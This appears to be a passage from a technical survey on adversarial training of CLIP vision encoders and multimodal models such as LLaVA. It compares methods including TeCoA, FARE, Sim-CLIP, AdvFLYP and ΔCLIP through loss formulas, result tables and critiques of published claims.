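The loss decides what the encoder keeps, because fine-tuning can change any property of the embeddings that the loss doesn't measure. Four methods make different choices about what the embedding of an attacked image has to match:

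| Method | Target for the attacked image's embedding | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Text embedding of its class | Labelled images |
| FARE | Original encoder's embedding of the clean image | Images |
| Sim-CLIP | Trained encoder's embedding of the clean image | Images |
| AdvFLYP | Text embedding of its own caption | Image-caption pairs |

### TeCoA

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in 2022. It is PGD-AT applied to CLIP's zero-shot classifier:

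$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{x_i' \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} -\log\frac{\exp\left(\cos(f_\theta(x_i'), g(t_{y_i}))/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\left(\cos(f_\theta(x_i'), g(t_k))/\tau\right)}.$$

The $K$ texts $t_k$ are descriptions of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

*Robust CLIP* points out two weaknesses of this loss. First, it measures an image's similarity only to those 1,000 texts, so similarities to all other texts can change. Second, TeCoA's loss is lowest when every photograph of a sports car lies close to the embedding of "a photo of a sports car", so training tends to pull together images of different sports car models. ImageNet has a few broad classes of car, while the Stanford Cars dataset requires the encoder to identify the exact model.

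The TeCoA loss also doesn't change with the length of the embedding, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. For example, if fine-tuning changes an image's embedding from (3, 4) to (6, 8), its length doubles, but its cosine similarity to every text stays the same. The change in length doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but it matters for a model such as LLaVA, which uses the encoder's output without normalizing its length.

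### FARE

FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) doesn't use text at all. With $f_0$ as a frozen copy of the original encoder, its loss for one image is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \|f_\theta(x') - f_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

The attack maximizes the squared distance between the perturbed image's embedding and the original embedding of the clean image, and training minimizes it. In the example above, doubling the embedding from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would not change the TeCoA loss but would give a squared distance of 25.

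FARE has no separate term for clean images and doesn't need one. The unaltered image is itself in the ball, so

$$\|f_\theta(x) - f_0(x)\|_2^2 \le L_{\text{FARE}}(x).$$

Training that lowers the worst-case distance therefore also limits how far the clean embedding can move. *Robust CLIP* proves that a small move has a small effect on zero-shot classification. For any text $t$,

$$\left|\cos(f_\theta(x), g(t)) - \cos(f_0(x), g(t))\right| \le \frac{2\,\|f_\theta(x) - f_0(x)\|_2}{\|f_0(x)\|_2}.$$

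The proof first scales all embeddings to length 1. The change in similarity to a text then can't exceed the distance between the two scaled image embeddings, and the triangle inequality bounds that distance by the right-hand side.

The bound is too loose to guarantee that predictions stay the same. Even a change of 0.05 in cosine similarity can alter a prediction, and the bound rules out a change that large only if the embedding moves by less than 2.5% of its length. The theorem gives a reason to expect FARE to preserve accuracy, but only tests can show how much.

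### Fitting a new encoder into LLaVA

A developer can replace LLaVA's encoder without retraining the rest of the model only if the new encoder gives similar outputs for ordinary images. *Robust CLIP* measured the average squared distance from the original clean embeddings on 500 ImageNet images. The superscripts give the training budget in units of 1/255:

| Encoder | Clean images | Images attacked at 4/255 |
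|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA² | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE² | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA's embeddings are fairly stable under attack, but fine-tuning has already moved them far from the original CLIP embeddings. The squared distance from the originals is more than three times as large for TeCoA⁴ on clean images as for FARE⁴ on attacked ones. LLaVA's projection layer therefore receives unfamiliar inputs from TeCoA even on clean images. In LLaVA-1.5, the CIDEr score on COCO captions falls from 115.5 with the original encoder to 109.9 with FARE² and 98.4 with TeCoA². Retraining the projection layer could correct for changes in embedding length, but it takes time and compute that FARE avoids.

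FARE's loss directly constrains only CLIP's final embedding, which CLIP computes from a single summary vector called the class token, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors from the second-last layer. In early experiments, including all the tokens in the loss took more memory and compute but didn't improve the results. Preserving the final embedding evidently preserves enough of the patch vectors too, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

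### Sim-CLIP

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaced FARE's squared distance with cosine similarity. Both embeddings come from the encoder being trained: $R_c = f_\theta(x)$ for the clean image and $R_p = f_\theta(x')$ for the attacked one. The loss is

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(R_p, \mathrm{sg}(R_c)) + \cos(R_c, \mathrm{sg}(R_p))\right].$$

The stop-gradient operation, sg, leaves a vector's value unchanged but treats the vector as a constant when computing the gradient. Hossain and Imteaj use it to prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same embedding, making every cosine similarity 1.

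The loss as published doesn't achieve this. The first term passes a gradient only through $R_p$ and the second only through $R_c$. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the two gradients add up to exactly half the gradient of $-\cos(R_p, R_c)$, the same loss without stop-gradients. The stop-gradients therefore don't change the direction of any update. An extra network on one side would break the symmetry, but the formula doesn't include one. The encoder probably avoids collapse because training lasts only two epochs at a low learning rate.

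Hossain and Imteaj's argument for cosine similarity, that squared distance favors pixel-level similarity over meaning, is also weak because FARE measures distances between embeddings, not pixels. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1, $\|u-v\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, so squared distance falls as cosine similarity rises. The main difference is that minimizing squared distance also preserves the embedding's length.

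Sim-CLIP's loss doesn't compare the fine-tuned encoder with a frozen copy of the original. If fine-tuning rotated all the image embeddings in the same way, the loss would stay the same, but the embeddings would no longer match CLIP's text embeddings. In theory, Sim-CLIP therefore preserves less of the original encoder than FARE does.

Sim-CLIP's measured advantage in zero-shot classification is small. Across six datasets attacked at 4/255, Sim-CLIP⁴ averages 24.4% accuracy, FARE⁴ 24.0% and TeCoA⁴ 21.4%. With 500 images per dataset, the difference between Sim-CLIP⁴ and FARE⁴ could be due to chance. Hossain and Imteaj also do not make clear how they generated the training attacks. They describe the method as unsupervised and discard ImageNet's labels, but their formula for PGD maximizes a loss that uses the true label.

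### Accuracy on ImageNet and on other datasets

*Robust CLIP* fine-tuned CLIP L/14 on ImageNet with TeCoA and FARE, then tested the encoders on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. The attack was APGD with two losses and 100 iterations each, on 1,000 images per dataset. In this table, "other" is the average over the 13 datasets:

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | Other, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | Other, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other, 4/255 |
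|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA² | 80.2% | 60.0% | 62.3% | 43.6% | 37.3% | 27.0% |
| FARE² | 74.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 43.1% | 16.6% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 75.2% | 54.2% | 60.6% | 42.3% | 44.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE⁴ | 70.4% | 61.1% | 52.4% | 45.9% | 33.3% | 32.4% |

TeCoA²'s clean accuracy on ImageNet is 5.3 points higher than the original CLIP's, because it was trained on ImageNet's labels. On the other datasets, its accuracy is 13.1 points lower. FARE uses the same images without labels, so its accuracy doesn't improve on ImageNet but falls less on the other datasets.

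Wang and colleagues evaluated the same encoders again on a wider range of tests. These are clean results. The last row is the share of COCO images for which the encoder ranks a correct caption first:

| Test | Original CLIP | TeCoA² | FARE² | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5% | 80.1% | 74.5% | 74.9% | 70.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 69.8% | 70.5% | 67.3% | 64.1% | 62.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8% | 32.5% | 40.6% | 19.8% | 23.7% |
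| ObjectNet | 68.9% | 47.6% | 53.4% | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9% | 50.2% | 70.5% | 37.8% | 63.8% |
| COCO captions | 56.4% | 40.3% | 53.6% | 32.9% | 45.9% |

TeCoA⁴ loses less than a point of accuracy on ImageNet but 40 points on Stanford Cars, falling from 77.9% to 37.8%. FARE⁴ loses 14 points on Stanford Cars and keeps much more of CLIP's ability to match images with captions. Both results fit the methods' loss functions, since FARE's is designed to preserve the whole embedding and TeCoA's only its match with ImageNet's classes.

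FARE's advantage is much smaller on difficult photographs. On ImageNet-A, FARE⁴'s accuracy is 23.7%, compared with 70.8% for the original CLIP. The pattern is similar on ObjectNet, which shows objects from odd angles and in unusual places. CLIP probably classifies many of these images by a narrow margin, so a small shift in the embedding is enough to change the prediction.

Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet because the dataset isn't diverse enough. The results for TeCoA² support this, since it gained 4.6 points over the original CLIP on ImageNet but only 0.7 on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set. Overfitting to labels can't explain FARE's losses, though FARE may still have adapted too closely to ImageNet's images.

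Under attack at 4/255, TeCoA⁴ does better than FARE⁴ on ImageNet, while FARE⁴ leads by half a point on average across the other datasets. That lead depends on PCAM, a two-class dataset of tissue images on which both encoders score 50.0% even without an attack, no better than guessing. Without PCAM, FARE⁴ averages 31.0% and TeCoA⁴ 30.9% at 4/255, but FARE⁴ leads by 3.7 points at 2/255.

Neither method makes CLIP reliable on fine-grained categories under attack. At 4/255, FARE⁴ correctly classifies 12.7% of Stanford Cars images and 2.6% of images in a dataset of aircraft models. Wang and colleagues attacked a different random sample of ImageNet images and measured accuracies of 42.5% for TeCoA⁴ and 35.4% for FARE⁴. Both differ by about two points from the figures in *Robust CLIP*, so differences between papers smaller than that mean little.

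### Choosing the training budget

A larger training budget usually makes the encoder more robust to large perturbations and less accurate on clean images. These are the changes from raising it from 2/255 to 4/255, averaged over the same 13 datasets:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | −5.8 points | −1.3 points | +4.9 points |
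| FARE | −5.9 points | +2.8 points | +11.9 points |

Raising the training budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by almost the same amount for TeCoA and FARE, but FARE gains far more robustness. Against attacks of at most 2/255, TeCoA⁴ is less robust than TeCoA², and its clean accuracy is also lower, whereas FARE⁴ is more robust than FARE². FARE² is a reasonable choice when clean accuracy matters most, but about half of the images it classifies correctly under attacks of 2/255 are misclassified at 4/255.

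*Robust CLIP* also trained the smaller CLIP B/32 with FARE, once at 1/255 and once at 4/255. Training at 1/255 lowered average clean accuracy on the 13 datasets from 64.1% to 60.5%. The resulting encoder's robust accuracy was 38.0% under attacks at 1/255 but 2.9% under attacks at 4/255. Training at 4/255 raised robust accuracy at that larger budget to 21.9% but lowered clean accuracy to 48.6%.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the size of the encoder. Training with FARE at 4/255 lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by 11.1 points for B/32 and 4.5 for L/14. On the other datasets, the losses were 15.5 points for B/32 and 12.0 for L/14. Many papers use B/32 because it takes less compute to train, but the same method may lose less accuracy on LLaVA's larger encoder than their results suggest.

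The learning rate has a similar effect to the budget. With FARE on B/32, raising the rate tenfold increased robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2%, but reduced average clean accuracy on other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. *Robust CLIP* chose the lower rate to preserve CLIP's performance on those datasets.

### AdvFLYP

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* argues that adversarial fine-tuning should resemble CLIP's original training. Its method, AdvFLYP, uses one million image-text pairs drawn at random from LAION-400M, a public collection of web data. It attacks CLIP's contrastive loss, $L_{\text{con}}$, over a batch of $N$ = 256 pairs:

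$$\min_\theta \max_{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N} L_{\text{con}}\left(\{(x_i + \delta_i,\, t_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\right), \qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The attack perturbs all images in the batch jointly because moving one image towards another image's caption raises the loss for both pairs. TeCoA attacks each image separately. Both methods keep the text encoder frozen.

Web captions are often inaccurate, and attacking them can distort the image embeddings. The full version of AdvFLYP therefore adds two kinds of penalty. One is PMG-AFT's pair of penalties on changed predictions. The other applies to the embeddings themselves:

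$$L_{\text{feat}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\|X'_\theta - X'_0\|_F + \|X'_\theta - X_\theta\|_F\right).$$

Each row of these matrices is an image embedding scaled to length 1. $X'_\theta$ and $X'_0$ contain the trained and original encoders' embeddings of the attacked images, and $X_\theta$ contains the trained encoder's embeddings of the clean ones. The Frobenius norm, $\|\cdot\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

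*Finetune Like You Pretrain* compared the methods on 14 datasets, using CLIP B/32 and a budget of 1/255 for both training and testing:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| Contrastive loss with ImageNet class names | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with prediction penalties | 53.9% | 37.4% |
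| AdvFLYP with embedding penalty | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| AdvFLYP with both | 55.8% | 37.7% |

AdvFLYP improves on TeCoA only when each image has its own text. With ImageNet class names as the texts, its contrastive loss gives about the same results as TeCoA. One problem is that a random batch of 256 images from 1,000 classes contains about 33 pairs of the same class, and the loss then treats the same text as right for one image in a pair and wrong for the other.

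The prediction penalties add 2.5 points of robust accuracy, and the embedding penalty adds 3.2 points of clean accuracy. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* added the same embedding penalty to TeCoA and gained only about a point of clean accuracy.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 100,000 web pairs left CLIP's average clean accuracy unchanged at 62.1%, while using 100,000 ImageNet images lowered it to 60.5%. The 6.2-point loss in the full version of AdvFLYP therefore probably comes from training on attacked images, not from the choice of dataset. Training on more pairs steadily improved both clean and robust accuracy. Larger batches raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy, perhaps because a good joint attack on more images is harder for PGD to find. Training the text encoder as well lowered both.

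The low robust accuracy of FARE in this comparison is suspicious. In the B/32 experiments in *Robust CLIP*, which also used 1/255 for training and attacks, FARE and TeCoA were about equally robust, at 38.0% and 38.2%. Slight differences in datasets and attacks between the two papers may explain why TeCoA scores 6 points lower here, but they seem less likely to explain why FARE scores 17 points lower.

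*Finetune Like You Pretrain* used two PGD steps in training, while *Robust CLIP* used ten. FARE may need more steps because at the start of training its loss has zero gradient at the original image, as the KL term in TRADES does.

The gain from AdvFLYP also shrinks at larger budgets. At 2/255, the full version reaches 20.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 16.6% for TeCoA. At 4/255, these figures fall to 4.0% and 2.5%, so neither B/32 model offers much protection at the budget the L/14 encoders are meant to withstand.

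### Captions instead of class names

Captions can also replace class names while the images stay the same. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) used a multimodal language model to write captions for ImageNet. A class name identifies one object, but a caption can also mention its colour, surroundings and what it is doing. The paper's method, QT-AFT, uses an attack that combines FARE's distance from the original embedding with a contrastive loss between images and captions.

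To see how the text changes the attack, Waseda and colleagues attacked 10,000 ImageNet images with different losses. They then measured the cosine similarity of each attacked image to the original image, its class description and its caption:

| Attack | Original image | Class description | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| TeCoA | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| FARE | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
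| Captions only | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| FARE with captions (QT-AFT) | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

TeCoA's attack lowers an image's similarity to its caption by 0.11, which is a lot on CLIP's scale, so Waseda and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that it has little effect on anything except the class description. QT-AFT's attack lowers caption similarity by twice as much, so training on images attacked this way should teach the encoder to preserve more of what a caption describes. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) also aims for attacks that change more of an image's meaning than just its match with a class name.

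QT-AFT averaged 51.6% clean accuracy on 16 datasets, compared with 50.3% for FARE and 43.3% for TeCoA. Waseda and colleagues also report that it had the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, both on average and on 12 of the 16 datasets. Their claim that it doesn't sacrifice clean accuracy holds only in comparison with other robust encoders, since QT-AFT scores 51.9% on ImageNet and even the original CLIP B/32 scores about 60%.

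The average gain over FARE was small, but it varied widely between datasets. Clean accuracy was 7.9 points higher on SUN397, a collection of scenes, but 8.5 points lower on flower species. Generated captions probably describe surroundings well but seldom name a species. Captions that described the properties of objects improved robustness more than captions that only named them, and removing the nouns helped with recognizing textures.

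*Finetune Like You Pretrain* provides separate evidence that captions help. It used another multimodal model to caption ImageNet, then trained CLIP B/32 with the contrastive loss and the prediction and embedding penalties. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 averaged 36.9% on the 14 datasets, compared with 33.3% for the contrastive loss with class names and only the prediction penalties. The embedding penalty added 0.3 points of robust accuracy to AdvFLYP, so most of the 3.6-point gain probably comes from the captions. Replacing the captioned ImageNet images with web data added another 0.8 points.

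## Adversarial pre-training on web-scale image-text data

Adversarial fine-tuning starts from an encoder that OpenAI trained on unaltered images and trains it briefly, usually on ImageNet alone. Adversarial pre-training instead attacks the images throughout contrastive pre-training, so the encoder learns from a much wider variety of perturbed images.

Compute is the main obstacle to adversarial pre-training on web-scale data. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) was the first paper to scale PGD-AT to ImageNet, and the run needed 53 workers. Web datasets are hundreds of times larger than ImageNet. The two projects that have trained on them, AdvXL and ΔCLIP, share authors at UC Santa Cruz, and both do most of the training on small images with weak attacks.

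### AdvXL's two stages

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, which trains for a long first stage on shrunken images with one or two PGD steps, then for a much shorter stage on full-size images with three steps.

Shrinking images saves so much compute because a vision transformer's compute is roughly proportional to the number of patches. With 16-by-16-pixel patches, a 224-by-224 image has 196 patches and a 112-by-112 image has 49. The idea comes from CLIPA, a method for ordinary, non-adversarial CLIP training that uses less compute. *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023) reports that a CLIPA model of size H/14 performed about as well as the same model from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, with about one fifteenth of the compute. Larger models lose less accuracy when trained on fewer patches. When Li, Wang and Xie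 (2023) dropped half the patches during fine-tuning in *CLIPA-v2*, ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.4 points for H/14 and 1.8 points for a small encoder.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested their schedule with a base-size transformer, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet. The robust figures are for 20-step PGD at 4/255:

| First stage | Second stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels, 1 step | 224 pixels, 3 steps | 75.5% | 54.5% |
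| 112 pixels, 1 step | 224 pixels, 3 steps | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 112 pixels, 3 steps | 224 pixels, 3 steps | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| 112 pixels, 1 step | 224 pixels, 1 step | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 112 pixels, 1 step | None | 68.5% | 39.3% |

Using small images in the first stage cut its compute by three quarters and lowered clean and robust accuracy by 2 to 2.5 points each. Taking three attack steps in that stage doubled its compute and didn't improve robustness. The second stage had a much larger effect, raising robust accuracy by 13.2 points. The model already had 39.3% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD before the second stage, so single-step training evidently didn't collapse here.

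Shrinking the image also worked better than discarding patches, presumably because a small image still shows the whole scene. Removing a random three quarters of the patches during the first stage produced a final model with only 67.3% clean and 46.5% robust accuracy.

### Larger models and datasets

Web images have captions instead of class labels, so on web data AdvXL attacks CLIP's contrastive loss in the first stage. The text encoder comes from CLIPA and stays frozen. Its size made almost no difference to the result. The second stage then trains on ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues varied the encoder, the first-stage dataset and the number of images seen, counting repeats:

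| Encoder | First-stage data | Images seen | Compute (10¹⁹ operations) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| L/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| H/14 | ImageNet | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
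| H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

ImageNet-21K has about 13 million labelled images in 19,000 classes. DataComp-1B is a web collection like LAION-400M, with about 1.3 billion image-text pairs.

Raising β in TRADES or the training budget in FARE trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Scaling up raised both, but robust accuracy rose more, narrowing the gap from 20.5 points to 15.1. At the same compute, replacing ImageNet with the more varied ImageNet-21K added 1.0 point of clean accuracy and 1.4 points of robust accuracy to L/16. Larger encoders seem to need more data, since moving from L/16 to H/14 added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy when training on ImageNet but 2.2 on ImageNet-21K.

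After another short stage at 336 pixels, H/14 reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 69.8% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The largest model, g/14, which has about a billion parameters, matched that clean accuracy and reached 71.0% under attack. The best earlier model reached 78.9% clean accuracy and 59.6% under attack, with about a twelfth of the compute. The g/14 model also reached 70.4% against ℓ2-bounded perturbations, about 14 points above the previous best, although it had trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

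AdvXL's second stage trains on ImageNet images, so the final models are ImageNet classifiers, and comparing their 83.9% accuracy with CLIP's zero-shot accuracy would be misleading. The scaling experiments show that scale helps adversarial training, but they don't include models trained on the same data without attacks, so they don't show how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

### ΔCLIP step by step

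ΔCLIP, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Double Visual Defense*, stays an image-text model throughout. It uses the joint attack on the contrastive loss that AdvFLYP later adopted for fine-tuning, but its vision encoder starts from scratch and sees 5.76 billion samples. Its training has four parts:

1. Pre-train a text encoder on clean data with the same schedule, then freeze it.
2. Take the images of DataComp-1B and mix their original web captions 1:1 with synthetic captions from Recap-DataComp-1B, a version of the dataset that a multimodal model captioned again.
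3. Train an H/14 vision encoder on attacked images. The loss is the contrastive loss plus a captioning loss, which rewards the model for generating the caption from the image.
4. Increase the image size and the strength of the attack over three stages.

Freezing the text encoder keeps the text embeddings from shifting to accommodate the perturbations. The captioning loss improved both clean and robust accuracy in Wang and colleagues' early experiments, though they give no figures.

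The three stages are as follows:

| Stage | Samples | Image size | Patches per image | PGD steps | Budget | Estimated share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.12 billion | 112 pixels | 64 | 2 | 4/255 | 52% |
| 2 | 512 million | 224 pixels | 256 | 3 | 4/255 | 28% |
| 3 | 128 million | 336 pixels | 576 | 4 | 8/255 | 20% |

The last stage uses 2% of the samples but takes about a fifth of the compute. Its image size matches the input of LLaVA-1.5, so the finished encoder can serve as LLaVA's vision encoder.

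### The extra compute

The shares in the table come from multiplying the number of samples, the number of patches and K + 1, where K is the number of PGD steps. This rough count ignores the text side, but it agrees with the AdvXL figures. Both put the compute for the H/14 run on DataComp-1B at 4.8 times that of the run on ImageNet-21K.

By the same count, ΔCLIP's vision encoder took about 3.5 times as much compute as ordinary training on the same images at the same sizes. Pre-training the text encoder probably adds about one more ordinary run, bringing the total to about 4.5 times. Without the staging, the adversarial run would have used 336 pixels and four attack steps throughout, and taken about nine times as much compute. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that the saving for their largest AdvXL model was about twentyfold.

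Actual training times suggest a similar ratio. The ΔCLIP run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, which has 256 Google chips, or about 43,000 chip-hours. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary H/14 model on DataComp-1B in an estimated 8,640 A100 GPU-hours, for about $13,600. The adversarial run therefore took roughly 5 times as many chip-hours, but the comparison is approximate because the hardware differs and the ordinary run used more images at lower resolution. Both estimates are at or just below the low end of the 5 to 10 times that Wang and colleagues give for adversarial training in general. The AdvXL paper cites a much wider range, 3 to 30 times.

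### ΔCLIP's accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested ΔCLIP as a zero-shot classifier on the same fifteen datasets as OpenAI's undefended model, with the same APGD attack at 4/255. The last row averages all fifteen:

| Dataset | OpenAI L/14-336, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, robust | TeCoA⁴, robust | FARE⁴, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 74.8% | 60.0% | 42.5% | 35.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4% | 91.7% | 88.0% | 8.5% | 12.7% |
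| Aircraft models | 33.3% | 40.3% | 30.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4% | 78.1% | 43.8% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% | 63.3% | 42.9% | 13.1% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5% | 46.1% | 21.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| EuroSAT | 61.4% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Average of fifteen | 73.4% | 71.2% | 54.6% | 25.0% | 23.8% |

ΔCLIP comes within about two points of OpenAI's model in average clean accuracy, while FARE⁴ averages 56.4% and TeCoA⁴ 50.5%. ΔCLIP is also more than twice as robust as either. The difference is largest on fine-grained categories, where fine-tuned encoders are weakest. On Stanford Cars, the attack lowers ΔCLIP's accuracy by less than four points.

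ΔCLIP fails most clearly on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images showing ten types of land use. Its clean accuracy there is 23.6 points lower than that of OpenAI's model, and its robust accuracy of 5.0% is worse than guessing. EuroSAT is the only one of the fifteen datasets on which a fine-tuned encoder is more robust than ΔCLIP. The fine-tuned encoders also have low clean accuracy on it, at 18% to 26%, so adversarial training itself may be part of the cause. Identifying land use in satellite images probably depends on faint textures, which a small perturbation can easily change.

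### A closer comparison for clean accuracy

ImageNet-A is the other large loss, with 46.1% against 77.5% for OpenAI's model. Wang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's private training data favours this dataset, and one of their baselines supports them: an ordinary OpenCLIP L/14 trained on LAION-400M scores 46.5%. But the ordinary H/14 from *CLIPA-v2* is a much closer match for ΔCLIP. It has the same size of vision encoder and the same final resolution, and it also trained on DataComp-1B. These are clean results:

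| Test | CLIPA-v2 H/14 | ΔCLIP H/14 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.8% | 74.8% | −7.0 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | 75.6% | 66.7% | −8.9 points |
| ImageNet-A | 82.7% | 46.1% | −36.6 points |
| ImageNet-R | 94.4% | 91.3% | −3.1 points |
| ObjectNet | 77.4% | 63.3% | −14.1 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 72.8% | 68.3% | −4.5 points |
| COCO, correct caption ranked first | 67.2% | 68.4% | +1.2 points |

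An ordinary model can therefore do very well on ImageNet-A without OpenAI's data. Wang and colleagues describe their models as robust at "little-to-no cost in clean data performance". That is fair compared with OpenAI's older and smaller encoder, where the loss on ImageNet is 1.8 points, but compared with this ordinary model the loss is 7 points.

Some of those 7 points may have causes other than the attacks. The CLIPA-v2 model saw 13.4 billion samples, more than twice as many as ΔCLIP. On another web dataset, LAION-2B, Li and colleagues found that using five times as many samples in the main stage raised ImageNet accuracy by 3.8 points, so the difference in samples here might account for about two points. ΔCLIP was also trained with synthetic captions and the captioning loss, which probably help it match images with captions and could explain why it loses nothing on COCO. It seems reasonable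 to guess that adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy by around five points.

Sample count cannot plausibly explain the loss on ImageNet-A. When Li and colleagues continued training the CLIPA-v2 model at 336 pixels instead of 224, its accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A but only 0.3 on ImageNet. Recognizing difficult photographs seems to depend more on fine detail, and an encoder trained to ignore small changes in pixel values may lose some of that detail.

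### Sources of the robustness gain

ΔCLIP differs from TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ in several ways besides when adversarial training began. Its vision encoder has about twice as many parameters and takes larger images, and it was trained on different data with richer captions. Its last training stage used a perturbation budget of 8/255, twice theirs.

On Stanford Cars, the ordinary OpenCLIP L/14 scores 89.6% and OpenAI's L/14 scores 77.9%, so ΔCLIP's high clean accuracy on cars probably comes from public web data. Its 88.0% accuracy under attack also requires adversarial training, since undefended encoders of this kind fall to zero. Varied data may be why adversarial training works so well on cars, since web captions, unlike ImageNet's labels, often name the exact car model.

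Encoder size seems to matter much less than adversarial pre-training. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested adversarially pre-trained encoders inside LLaVA against a FARE⁴ encoder that they had retrained at 336 pixels. Under their strongest attack at 8/255, the average CIDEr score on two captioning datasets was 13.0 with FARE⁴ and 41.6 with an adversarially pre-trained encoder of the same size, L/14. A larger adversarially pre-trained encoder, H/14, raised the score only to 44.2.

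That comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the starting point from the effect of the data. A direct test would take an ordinary H/14 pre-trained on DataComp-1B and adversarially fine-tune it on several hundred million pairs from the same dataset. If it came close to ΔCLIP, developers could skip most of the adversarial pre-training. No such experiment seems to have been published. AdvXL's results give some reason for optimism, because it could leave most of the attack strength to its short second stage, but even its first stage used attacked images.

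Malik and colleagues also tested whether the type of pre-training data affects how well an encoder works beyond ImageNet. They fitted a linear map from each robust encoder's features to CLIP's embedding space, then measured zero-shot accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255. AdvXL's H and g models kept strong zero-shot performance across the datasets, even though they had finished training as ImageNet classifiers. Four encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet did much worse, but they were also smaller, which may explain part of the gap.

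This 2026 study is the main follow-up to AdvXL and ΔCLIP so far, and it reuses existing encoders instead of pre-training new ones. It is a useful outside check on their robustness, but nobody seems to have independently replicated the training recipe at this scale yet.

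## Adversarial training of multimodal language models

A developer can adversarially train LLaVA's projection layer and language model as well as its vision encoder. The attack then targets the written answer. Given an image $x$, a question $q$ and a correct answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it looks for the permitted change that makes the correct answer least likely. Training then raises the probability of that answer on the attacked image:

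$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x+\delta,\, q)\right].$$

Here φ denotes the weights the developer trains. Wang and colleagues call this adversarial visual instruction tuning, and Malik and colleagues use the same objective.

Each term in the sum is conditioned on the correct earlier tokens $y_{<t}$, even if the model would have written something else. Suppose the correct answer is "bald eagle", with one token per word. The model gives "bald" a probability of 0.9 and then "eagle" 0.8, so the loss is 0.33. An attack that lowers the first probability to 0.1 and leaves the second at 0.8 raises the loss to 2.53. In normal use the model continues from its own words, so one wrong word at the start can change the whole answer.

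### Three routes to a more robust LLaVA

| Route | Trained on attacked images | Trained on clean images | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the encoder | Vision encoder | Nothing further | FARE, AdPO |
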